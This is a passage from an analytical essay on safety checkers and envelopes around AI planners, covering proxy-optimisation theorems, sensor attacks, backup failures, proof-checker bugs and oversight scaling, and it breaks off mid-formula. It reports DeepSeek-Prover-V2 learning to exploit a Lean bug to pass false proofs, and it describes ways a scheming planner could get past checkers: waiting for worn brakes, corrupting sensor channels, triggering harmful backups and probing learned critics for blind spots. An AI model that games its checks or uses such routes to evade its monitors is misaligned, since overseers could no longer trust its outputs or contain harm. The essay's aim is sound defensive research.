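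An envelope's protection also depends on whether the planner or the checker learns the general rule. A scheming planner could learn the rule perfectly without having the goal of following it. If the checker learns the rule, the envelope doesn't rely on the planner's goals, but the checker's learned judgments of harm will contain errors that the planner can search for.

### Measures that leave something out

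Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about what happens when a robot optimises a measure that omits some of what people value. They describe the world by $L$ quantities that people want more of, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The true value of a state is $U(s)$. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and each quantity has a lowest possible value $b_i$. Both $U$ and $C$ are continuous and strictly increasing in every quantity, so more of anything is better but uses up resources. The robot's measure depends on only $J < L$ of the quantities and is also continuous and strictly increasing in those quantities. The robot eventually maximises this measure.

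If the world settles into a final state, every omitted quantity is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted quantity slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, so the state would not be final.

The main theorem concerns how bad this can get. It applies when the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete measure eventually drives true value down to any level $u$, however low, provided that an omitted quantity can fall far enough.

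Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that the site starts with 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the measure counts only revenue and engagement, the robot raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero. The measure rises from 10 to 14.1, while true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

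The loss is modest here because the omitted quantities can't fall below zero. A NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem as roughly the claim that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. Neth makes a similar criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* and adds that the compactness condition wrongly excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Optimising an incomplete measure can even increase true value. If the website had started with 3 of each, its true value would have risen from 12 to 14.1.

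Neth therefore suggests a different condition, which requires that some omitted quantity is now above its minimum and that every possible state with that quantity at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, optimising the measure will eventually make things worse than they are now. The website meets the condition if it starts with 5 of each, but not if it starts with 3. Neither version of the result predicts how soon the loss will come.

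The theorem is about a robot's goal, but the short proof also applies to an envelope. Suppose the specification sets a minimum for some of the quantities that the planner's score leaves out. The planner can no longer push these below the minimum, but even without aiming to cause harm, it can still lower any quantity that neither the score nor the specification covers and use the freed resources to raise its score.

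A hostile planner could do worse. In the worst case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot accepts an enormous loss of something its measure omits in exchange for a tiny gain in the measure. They prove that people can then guarantee themselves nothing better than switching the robot off immediately and gaining nothing. They get a better result by letting people update the measure regularly, but this requires a robot that changes the world slowly and wastes no resources, and a scheming planner need not do either.

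### Why a car has less to exploit

In the theorem, the size of the loss depends on how far the quantities that the safety rules omit can fall. A single car can kill people, but the harm it can do is limited because it can be in only one place at a time and other people can often intervene. In Austin, for example, a police officer got into a robotaxi and drove it out of the way.

A car's planner also has few actions to choose from. If a checker divides steering and acceleration into 20 levels each, there are 400 possible actions in a cycle, and it can test them all. A software agent that writes a command of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible commands. To prevent collisions, the car's checker does not need to examine the vast number of routes that its actions can form over many cycles. A collision depends on the physical state, so the safety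 proof can proceed one cycle at a time.

This advantage shrinks when one planner controls many cars. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis, including one blamed on a phone network overloaded by a nearby concert. A hostile planner running a fleet could deliberately block a district while every car kept to the distance rules.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

An envelope can either forbid listed actions or permit only listed actions. If the engineers overlook something, a list of forbidden actions lets a harm through, whereas a list of permitted actions makes the system less useful. For this reason, Arbital recommends that advanced AIs work within conservative lists of permitted strategies.

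Suppose an agent can take 1,000 kinds of action, 20 of them harmful, and engineers have time to study 200 chosen at random. On average, those 200 include 4 harmful kinds and 196 harmless ones.

| List | Harmful actions still available | Harmless actions still available |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the 4 found to be harmful | 16 of 20 | 980 of 980 |
| Permits the 196 found to be harmless | 0 of 20 | 196 of 980 |

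An indifferent planner that picked at random under the forbidden list would choose a harmful action about 1.6 per cent of the time, and a hostile one could do so every time. The permitted list stops both, but it rules out 80 per cent of the harmless actions. Engineers can reduce this loss by studying the most useful actions first. If they mistakenly judged one of the 4 harmful actions harmless, the permitted list would contain one harmful action and the forbidden list would leave 17 available.

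The incomplete-measure model gives some support to permitted lists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable measure rises only when true value does, if the robot keeps constant every quantity the measure omits. Permitted lists are meant to do something similar by excluding actions whose side effects nobody has studied. But as Neth objects, it may be impossible to keep constant what nobody can measure, and an action that looked harmless when studied may still have effects the engineers missed.

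A collision envelope already combines the two approaches. It rejects any action it can't show to be safe, but an action counts as safe if it avoids a list of forbidden outcomes.

Stricter rules soon limit how well a car can drive. Without RSS's limit on how hard the car in front can brake, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the safe distance in the earlier example would grow from 102.75 to 159 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They also reject a rule allowing lane changes only when they affect nobody else. A commenter on Manheim's post expected this problem to defeat the whole approach, because the code around the AI would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe.

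A list of permitted actions also has to cover combinations of actions. Turning into a narrow street and stopping there are each usually harmless, but together they can block an ambulance. A shuttle avoids most such combinations if it may drive only one approved route and, except in an emergency, stop only in approved bays. These limits also keep it from taking passengers to the wrong town, but they rule out most of the towns passengers might want to reach.

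## Assumptions that the planner can make false

Even a specification that covers every harm protects people only if the theorem's other four premises hold. These concern the world model, the sensing, the checker and the backup. Engineers usually estimate how often each premise fails by chance, but a hostile planner can wait for such a failure and sometimes cause one.

### Worn brakes

In the earlier RSS example, the required distance of 102.75 metres at 30 metres per second is based on the car's brakes slowing it by at least 4 metres per second squared. If the brakes are worn and manage only 3, the car needs about 145 metres, as it did on a slippery road. A checker still set to 4 will let the car drive 43 metres too close. If the front car then brakes at the maximum rate used in the RSS calculation, the rear car hits it at 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h.

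An indifferent planner will rarely run into this problem. Suppose the brakes are this worn in one cycle out of 1,000, the car follows at the minimum distance in one cycle out of 100, and the car in front begins an emergency stop in one cycle out of a million. If these events are independent, they coincide once in 100 billion cycles, or about once in 300 years of driving at ten cycles a second.

A hostile planner can always follow at the minimum distance and wait for the brakes to wear, so that only the emergency stop is left to chance. It can then expect a crash after about 28 hours. It can avoid that wait by driving towards a stationary queue, where the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 159 metres but the car with worn brakes needs 201.7 metres. If it speeds up during its response time, it again hits the last car at 16 metres per second.

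Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list other things that weaken a car's brakes, including overheating, splashes from puddles and low tyre tread. A planner could cause some of these without breaking any RSS rule, for example by braking repeatedly on a long descent before approaching a queue. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes now and then, which would catch gradual wear. But if the planner chooses when to run the test, it can test the brakes while they are cool and overheat them afterwards.

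### Treating the world as an opponent

Engineers can assume that the brakes are always as weak as they could be, instead of estimating how often they are weak. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability makes this worst-case assumption about every disturbance in the world model. Like Bloem and colleagues' method for building shields, it treats safety as a two-player game, but it also calculates how far the system can stay from harm. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) gives a version that works in discrete steps.

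Let $c(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to a wall, with negative values for states that break a rule. The calculation starts from a final step $T$, where $V_T(x) = c(x)$, and works backwards:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big(c(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V_{k+1}(f(x,u,d))\Big)$$

Here $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from step $k$ onwards if the controller chooses the best actions $u$ and an opponent, after seeing each action, chooses the worst disturbance $d$. As the number of steps grows, $V_k$ converges to a function $V$, and the states where $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set. The checker accepts an action only if $V$ will still be at least zero after the worst disturbance.

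Suppose a car approaches a wall at 30 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it at somewhere between 3 and 4 metres per second squared. The opponent always picks 3, so the checker brakes 150 metres from the wall instead of the 112.5 metres that would be enough at 4. A hostile planner gains nothing by wearing the brakes down to 3, because the checker already assumes they are that weak. The guarantee would hold even if an accomplice of the planner controlled the disturbances, as long as they stayed within the bounds.

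Braking late becomes dangerous again outside the bounds. If the brakes fall to 2.5, the car hits the wall at about 44 km/h. The calculation also doesn't cover harms that $c$ leaves out, false measurements or bugs in the checker's code, because the model doesn't include them as disturbances.

Wider bounds cover more cases but require more caution. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distances that RSS would require at 25 metres per second with a response time of half a second. These are the results when the front car's braking has no upper limit:

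| Weakest braking of the rear car | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) | 49 metres |
| 0.4 g | 102 metres |
| 0.1 g | 370 metres |
| 0.05 g | 727 metres |

A car that always allowed for ice would have to stay more than half a kilometre behind the car in front on a dry summer day, and other drivers are unlikely to tolerate that. Sometimes even a long distance is not enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that starts down into a steep valley on dry road and then slides on ice. The car in front, which has already slid through the bottom and up the other side, slides back down into it.

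To avoid such extreme caution, they propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road. Engineers set braking limits for each region and prove that the car is safe within them, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The proof holds whenever the car has picked the right region, so the remaining uncertainty is the probability that it has picked the wrong one. *Slow Down, Move Over* likewise treats whether the proof applies as the question that remains after a safety proof, and its case study uses monitors to check this during driving.

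A low probability of picking the wrong region is reassuring with an ordinary planner, but a hostile planner could look for places where the car's estimate of the road surface is out of date, such as the first few metres of ice after dry tarmac. Using narrower regions wastes less distance but makes safety depend more on recognising the region correctly.

### When the measurements are false

Even a perfect worst-case calculation has to start from the system's current state, which the checker knows only through sensors. If sensors fail by chance, the checker can reduce errors by comparing several. Suppose three speed sensors each give a wrong reading in one cycle out of 1,000, independently, and the checker uses the middle reading. That reading can be wrong only when at least two sensors are wrong, which happens in about three cycles out of a million.

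The guarantee holds if an attacker controls one of the three sensors, because the middle reading still lies within the range of the two honest ones. An attacker who controls two can set the middle reading to any value in every cycle, so the guarantee fails completely.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In the paper, a learned controller balances the load between cells in a mobile phone network, and the checker relies partly on measurements from people's phones. The attacker can write any values on up to $q$ measurement channels and also influence the controller.

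The result depends on 2q-sparse observability, which means that the checker could still work out the system's state from the readings over time after losing any $2q$ channels. With noiseless measurements, a checker that intervenes only when the state has really left its normal range can guarantee safety if and only if the system has this property. The "only if" part also requires that the learned controller can physically push the system into the states that the attack hides. Three identical speed sensors meet the condition for $q = 1$, because one sensor is still enough after losing two.

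The number is $2q$ and not $q$ because the checker doesn't know which channels are corrupt. Suppose a dangerous change in the state shows up on only $2q$ channels. The attacker cancels it on the $q$ channels it controls, and the other $q$ still show it. But the readings would be the same if the state were safe and an attacker had corrupted those other $q$ channels instead. Both explanations involve $q$ corrupted channels, so the checker can't rule out either one. With random errors, more readings would eventually settle the question, but here both explanations give identical readings at every step, so even a better detector couldn't distinguish them.

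Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, which could tolerate one corrupted channel, and then corrupted two. Different checkers responded as follows over 30 steps:

| What the checker does | Largest deviation in load (safe limit 1) | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses a single best-fitting estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
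| Allows for every possible explanation | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Intervenes whenever the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |

A checker that allows for every explanation stays safe because the true one is always among them. With noisy measurements this still works if the noise has a known limit $\bar v$, but the range of possible states can then be as wide as

$$D = \frac{2\bar v}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly a change in the state still shows up after the loss of any $2q$ channels. In one of Al-Eryani's examples, $\gamma$ is 0.913 and the checker can afford a range of 0.1 before it starts interrupting safe operation. That allows for noise up to about 0.046. If $\gamma$ is zero, the range has no limit and the backup stays in charge permanently. The attack then costs the system its usefulness instead of its safety. Even in a system that meets the condition, an attacker who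 can push the state close enough to the limit can force the backup to take over.

Measurements that the attacker cannot alter are a better defence. Some of the network's channels are counters that sit inside the base stations and that phones can't forge. The simulated network tolerated one corrupted channel when it had two of these counters. Three alone were enough to work out the state, even with all six phone-based channels corrupted. The equivalent in a car would be enough speed and distance sensors that are wired directly to the checker and that the planner can't write to.

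A checker that reads only messages from other agents has no such channel. Al-Eryani tested such a checker, which scores each agent by how well its reports match what the others expect. When one agent was simply wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But under the measurement attack, no score fell below 0.48, even as the load reached 35 times the safe limit. All the agents honestly reported what they had inferred from corrupted data, so their reports agreed.

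The attack needs an accurate model of the system. It became detectable in 76 per cent of trials when the attacker's model was wrong by 0.5 per cent, and in 92 per cent when it was wrong by 1 per cent. This need for accuracy protects against a weak attacker, but probably much less against a planner that models the system better than its engineers do. Al-Eryani's network is a small, simplified simulation, so the numbers of channels will differ in other systems, but the argument about identical readings does not depend on those numbers.

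### A filter that allows for false images

Rober, Rose and How's filter, GUARDIAN, guards against an attacker who can change every reading slightly, rather than one who can change a few readings by any amount. It is for machines that use a neural network to estimate their state, for example from camera images. Changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network's estimates badly wrong.

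When an image arrives, the filter considers every original image that the attacker could have started from, if it changed each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ (here the strength of the attack). Verification software calculates limits on the network's estimates for all of these images at once. The filter widens the limits by the network's ordinary error and gets a set of states $\bar X$ that must include the true one. It accepts the planner's action $u$ only if

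$$\min_{s \in \bar X}\;\min_{d}\; V(f(s,u,d)) \ge 0$$

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi test, except that the opponent also chooses the true state from $\bar X$. If the planner's action fails the test, the filter picks the action whose worst-case outcome is best.

Sometimes $\bar X$ is so large that no action is safe from every state in it. The proof still holds if one direction of control, such as steering right, helps in every state in $\bar X$ near the edge of the safe set. The filter then applies as much control as it can in that direction. This keeps the true state in the safe set, where it was before.

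Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 metres per second and estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway when there was no filter, but the filter kept it on. For about three metres of the filtered run, some of the positions in $\bar X$ were outside the safe set, and the filter commanded a full right turn. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths that the aircraft might really have been on, given the images, and all stayed safe. In a second test, a robot located itself by its distances to four landmarks. The attack pushed the robot out of bounds despite an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi filter, while GUARDIAN kept it inside and became more cautious where the landmarks' layout made the attack more effective.

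The guarantee requires engineers to know the largest change that an attacker can make, and the filter becomes more cautious as they raise that limit. The proof covers only systems with a single control input, though Rober and colleagues could split the robot's motion into two such systems. Computing $V$ also requires a grid over all possible states, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, the aircraft's three dimensions need a million points, and six would need a trillion.

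Neither defence would stop a planner that could replace the whole image from a car's only camera. The change would be far too large for GUARDIAN to handle, and Al-Eryani's condition is not met if there is nothing trustworthy to compare the camera with.

### Bugs around the proof

A checker can also fail because its code doesn't do what the proof assumes. Machine-checked proofs about code greatly reduce this risk, but they leave some code outside the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

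| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

By comparison, one year of bug reports for four similar systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs. The proofs therefore seem to have worked where they applied. The bugs in the systems with proofs were at the edges of what the proofs covered, in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

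Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from events such as lost packets, crashes or a computer that had fallen behind. An ordinary program triggers these events by chance, though a hostile one might cause some of them by overloading the system. Two other bugs depended on what a user sent. In one, text with a hidden line break made the server carry out an extra command. A planner is in the same position as that user, because the checker takes its proposals as input. A driving planner that sends only a steering angle and an acceleration has few ways to exploit such a bug, but a planner that sends long text has many more.

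The bugs in the verification tools could be even more useful to an AI that helped to write its own checker. One tool approved every program, even those that asserted something false, if its proof-search software crashed, and a hostile programmer could cause that crash on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of these tools matters more when the programmer is an adversary. The specification could also fail. The researchers changed seven lines to disable one system's protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification.

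These systems were research prototypes, and later work has found similar problems elsewhere. Koopman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the RSS distance formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the rear car's brakes are twice as good, at 8 metres per second squared against 4. With the response time and acceleration used earlier, the formula gives

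$$31 + \frac{32^2}{16} - \frac{30^2}{8} = -17.5$$

and therefore requires no distance at all. But if the cars were almost touching, the rear one would run into the front one during its response time. A checker could apply the formula without a single coding error and still permit this. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover such cases.

Al-Eryani gives a more recent example from the software that calculates how many corrupted channels a network can tolerate. For some safety rules, a natural guard against rounding errors never takes effect, so the software reports that the network can tolerate three corrupted channels when it can tolerate only two. Calculating the answer by a second method revealed this mistake, but testing the guard did not.

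### When the backup does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a collision, and dragged her along the road. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and should have kept the car where it was.

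In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the timing from investigators' reports. The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, which left no time for a person to intervene. By the time remote operators connected, the car was already moving. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour and might have continued for 100 feet, but a wheel slipped against her legs and the software registered a fault. A side camera had her legs in view throughout.

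Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision like this, with a risk of serious injury, could happen by chance once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

That rate would not apply to a planner that knew when its backup was dangerous, because such a planner can trigger the backup at any time by proposing an action that the checker has to reject. If the backup brakes the car to a halt, for example, a hostile planner can wait until the car is on a level crossing and then propose a swerve into another car. The backup therefore has to be harmless in every situation where the planner can trigger it, including rare ones.

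No single action is harmless in every situation. Cruise changed its software so that the car would have stayed still after the October crash, but a car that stays still can block an ambulance. To choose between stopping and pulling over, the backup must understand the situation, which it can misjudge, as Cruise's software did. The industry calls the state a car should reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop, not minimal risk. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes four years of efforts to add a minimum requirement to the definition.

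A backup that is safe for one car may also be unsafe when a whole fleet uses it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), they sent so many requests at once that the responses were delayed. A few months later, a malfunction stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a fast road. Nobody reported any injuries.

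A hostile planner that wanted to block a district could cause such a surge deliberately. Suppose 2,500 cars each need a minute of human help once an hour. 42 operators can handle the requests if they are evenly spread, but if all the requests arrive at once, the last car waits almost an hour.

The backup may also be harmless but too weak. Al-Eryani tested this with an attacker who used real phones to put extra load on one cell and forged nothing. The backup controller kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period, but not with five. The checker had accurate measurements throughout and switched to the backup correctly, but the backup had too little control over the network to handle the load.

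## When the checker is less capable than the planner

A planner that understands the world much better than its checker will usually be better at finding gaps. How much this helps the planner depends on which of two jobs the checker has.

A checker may have to verify certificates, which are pieces of evidence that settle a question once checked against exact rules. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, even if the numbers came from a liar. A checker may also have to judge whether something is harmful when no exact rule settles the matter, such as whether a long program hides a trap or an email will manipulate its reader. A clever author can make either look innocent, and a less capable checker may not notice.

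*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that the source of a certificate doesn't affect whether a verifier is right to accept it. Let $R(a,w)$ be a test that a program can always finish, such as whether $w$ is a correct proof of statement $a$. A proposer offers one candidate $w$ after another, and the verifier answers "yes" as soon as $R(a,w)$ holds. That "yes" is correct whatever the proposer is, and a better proposer only makes good candidates arrive sooner. The paper adds that no such verifier exists for claims learned from data, because the truth of those claims depends on the world as well as on definitions.

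A car's collision checker mostly tests plans against a given world model and specification. It needs only arithmetic to confirm that a car at 30 metres per second can stop in 56.25 metres, and a more capable planner can't change that result. The planner's ability could even be useful. If the checker's only backup is braking, it never lets the car get closer than 56.25 metres to a wall at that speed. But the planner may find a swerve into an empty lane that would also avoid the wall, and submit it with its proposal. The checker can then simulate the swerve, store it as the new backup and let the car go closer. The guarantee is as strong as before, although the checker could not have found the manoeuvre itself.

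### Checking a proof that nobody could read

Mathematics provides the best case for a weak checker. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

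ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the work took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet. One of the independent checkers, nanoda, finished checking it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

That figure comes from Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, which also explains how Lean divides the work. A large program, the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI has written, with all its shortcuts, into a minimal formal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows a rule, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B". The kernel never has to find the next step, which is the hard part of mathematics. If there are ten possible steps at each point, a search for a 20-step proof faces 10²⁰ sequences,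 but checking the finished proof takes 20 checks.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. That statement may not mean what its writers intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and so does dividing 2 by 0. A careless translation can therefore make a hard problem trivial or impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited about 10,000 problems, some of them versions of the same problem, from five sets that researchers use to test AI provers. They found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions.

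People also have to check the axioms, which the proof assumes without proving. Anyone who can add the conclusion as an axiom can prove it in one line. According to Xataka, the Riemann proof passes both checks: it uses a one-line definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that Alpöge did not write, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. People must also trust the other library definitions that this one depends on, but the amount they have to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

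### Flaws in the proof tools

AI provers have also benefited from errors in the tools that check them. In 2025, members of the Lean community found that an older version of Lean had accepted at least three false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. An error in Lean's outer layers had let the proofs skip the kernel. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the model had learned to produce proofs that triggered this error, which newer versions of Lean had already fixed. In another discussion, a community member suggested that the model might also have learned to recognise and exploit wrongly translated statements.

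Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, looked for more such cases in a set of university competition problems. For the smaller version of the model, they audited every proof that had passed the usual checks. The audit removed 4 proofs when the model had 32 attempts at each problem and 8 when it had 128. When a tree search guided the attempts, the audit removed 11 and 19 proofs, respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher numbers to the search. The model fits the definition of an optimizing planner, because it used a gap that raised its score, and nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone.

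Lean's developers responded with a stricter tool, comparator, which compares a submitted proof with a trusted copy of the statement and allows only a conservative set of axioms. But in a release note of 28 July, Lean (2026) disclosed a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem, even with comparator in use. The bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The previous week, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparator did protect against that one.

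Independent checkers are a further defence. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This protects well against accidents, as several speed sensors do in a car. But a hostile prover can exploit a different bug in each checker. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit the July bug in the kernel and a different bug in the checker nanoda, which did not have the July bug. Extra checkers still make an attack harder, because the prover has to find a bug in every one.

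The communities that verified the Riemann proof guarded against this threat by using several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export, a file that lists the proof's contents but contains no code that could run and interfere with the checker. A car's checker gets the same protection when the planner is allowed to send it only a steering angle and an acceleration.

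Experts disagree about how long these defences will hold. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a false AI-made proof of a significant result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention within a year. Max expects this to happen, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat and nobody can guarantee that software is secure. Thomas, who works on Lean, also expects AIs to find and exploit more bugs. But he thinks a trick built to pass one test usually looks odd under another, and that experts can inspect the exported proof in as many ways as they like without running the attacker's code.

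A capability gap matters somewhat even for certificates, because a more capable prover is better at finding bugs in the checker. But a small kernel has a limited number of bugs, fixing one blocks every proof that relied on it, and a kernel with no bugs rejects every false proof, however capable the prover.

### Networks that estimate danger

Engineers who have no exact test for danger can train a neural network to estimate it. Such a network is a safety critic. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained one to keep a humanoid robot from hitting people. The exact value of an action $a$ in state $s$ would come from a version of the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation that has no opponent and measures harm, $h(s)$, instead of a safety margin:

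$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big(h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The action is safe if $Q(s,a)$ is zero or less. The robot has 29 degrees of freedom, far too many to calculate $Q$ exactly, so the critic learns an approximation from recorded experience.

Critics of this kind are least reliable in situations unlike their training data. Training corrects an estimate only where there is a recording to compare it with, so elsewhere the estimate can be wrong by any amount. The equation makes this worse because it takes the minimum over the next actions, which tends to select actions whose harm the critic underestimates. The low estimate becomes part of the training target for the previous state, so the error can spread backwards. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising backup actions that differ from recorded ones.

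A hostile planner with a copy of the critic can search for these errors by testing dangerous actions on the copy until it accepts one.

In FAITH, a second network adjusts the planner's proposals to satisfy the critic. In simulated walking, the robot kept clear of a protected area in 99.95 per cent of cases and still earned 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. It learned to fall away from the area when a strong push made a fall hard to avoid. Zhang and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the best safe performance. They state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the controller they deployed, because their learned filter only approximates a perfect one. The 99.95 per cent figure comes from tests with a planner trained to earn reward behind the filter. A planner trained to get past the filter might be much better at causing harm.

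Learned world models can wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas. For one of these areas, the training data contained no examples of the car entering. When the model simulated the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place, because it had learned to predict safe places. A filter that relied on this model would let the car drive in.

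Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions disagree. If $\ell(z)$ is the model's estimate of the safety margin in state $z$, and $u$ is the disagreement, the filter uses the margin

$$\min\big(\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big)$$

which is negative if the model predicts a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. (The constant $\kappa$ only puts the two on a common scale.) The filter then plans ahead to avoid both kinds of state. In simulation and on a real robot arm, including one that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, it prevented failures even though the training data covered few of the ways things could go wrong.

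The threshold's statistical guarantee covers only familiar situations. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ using recordings held back from training, so that the filter recognises at least, say, 95 per cent of familiar transitions as familiar. By definition they have no recordings of unfamiliar transitions, so they have no corresponding figure for how many dangerous surprises the filter catches. A hostile planner would look for a surprise that all the networks get wrong in the same way, and one could well exist because the networks all learned from the same data.

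### Superhuman Go programs with blind spots

A checker can be far more capable than the planner and still have blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Typically, KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

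KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and such positions rarely arose in those games, so its great average strength was a poor guide to how it would play in them. It also remained vulnerable after training against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that showed the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, usually with another version of the ring.

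The software that enforces the rules of Go worked correctly in all of these games. It only checks whether each move is legal and counts the score at the end, so it can be reliable without being able to play Go. KataGo had to judge who was winning, which no simple rule can determine, and it failed despite its superhuman ability.

The attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A planner could do the same with a learned checker if it had a copy of the network or could send it unlimited queries, but it might have neither. Keeping the checker secret and limiting queries would slow the search for blind spots but would not remove them.

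### Overseers that fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how judging gets harder as the overseer falls behind. They set language models against each other in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They rated the models separately in the two roles with the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

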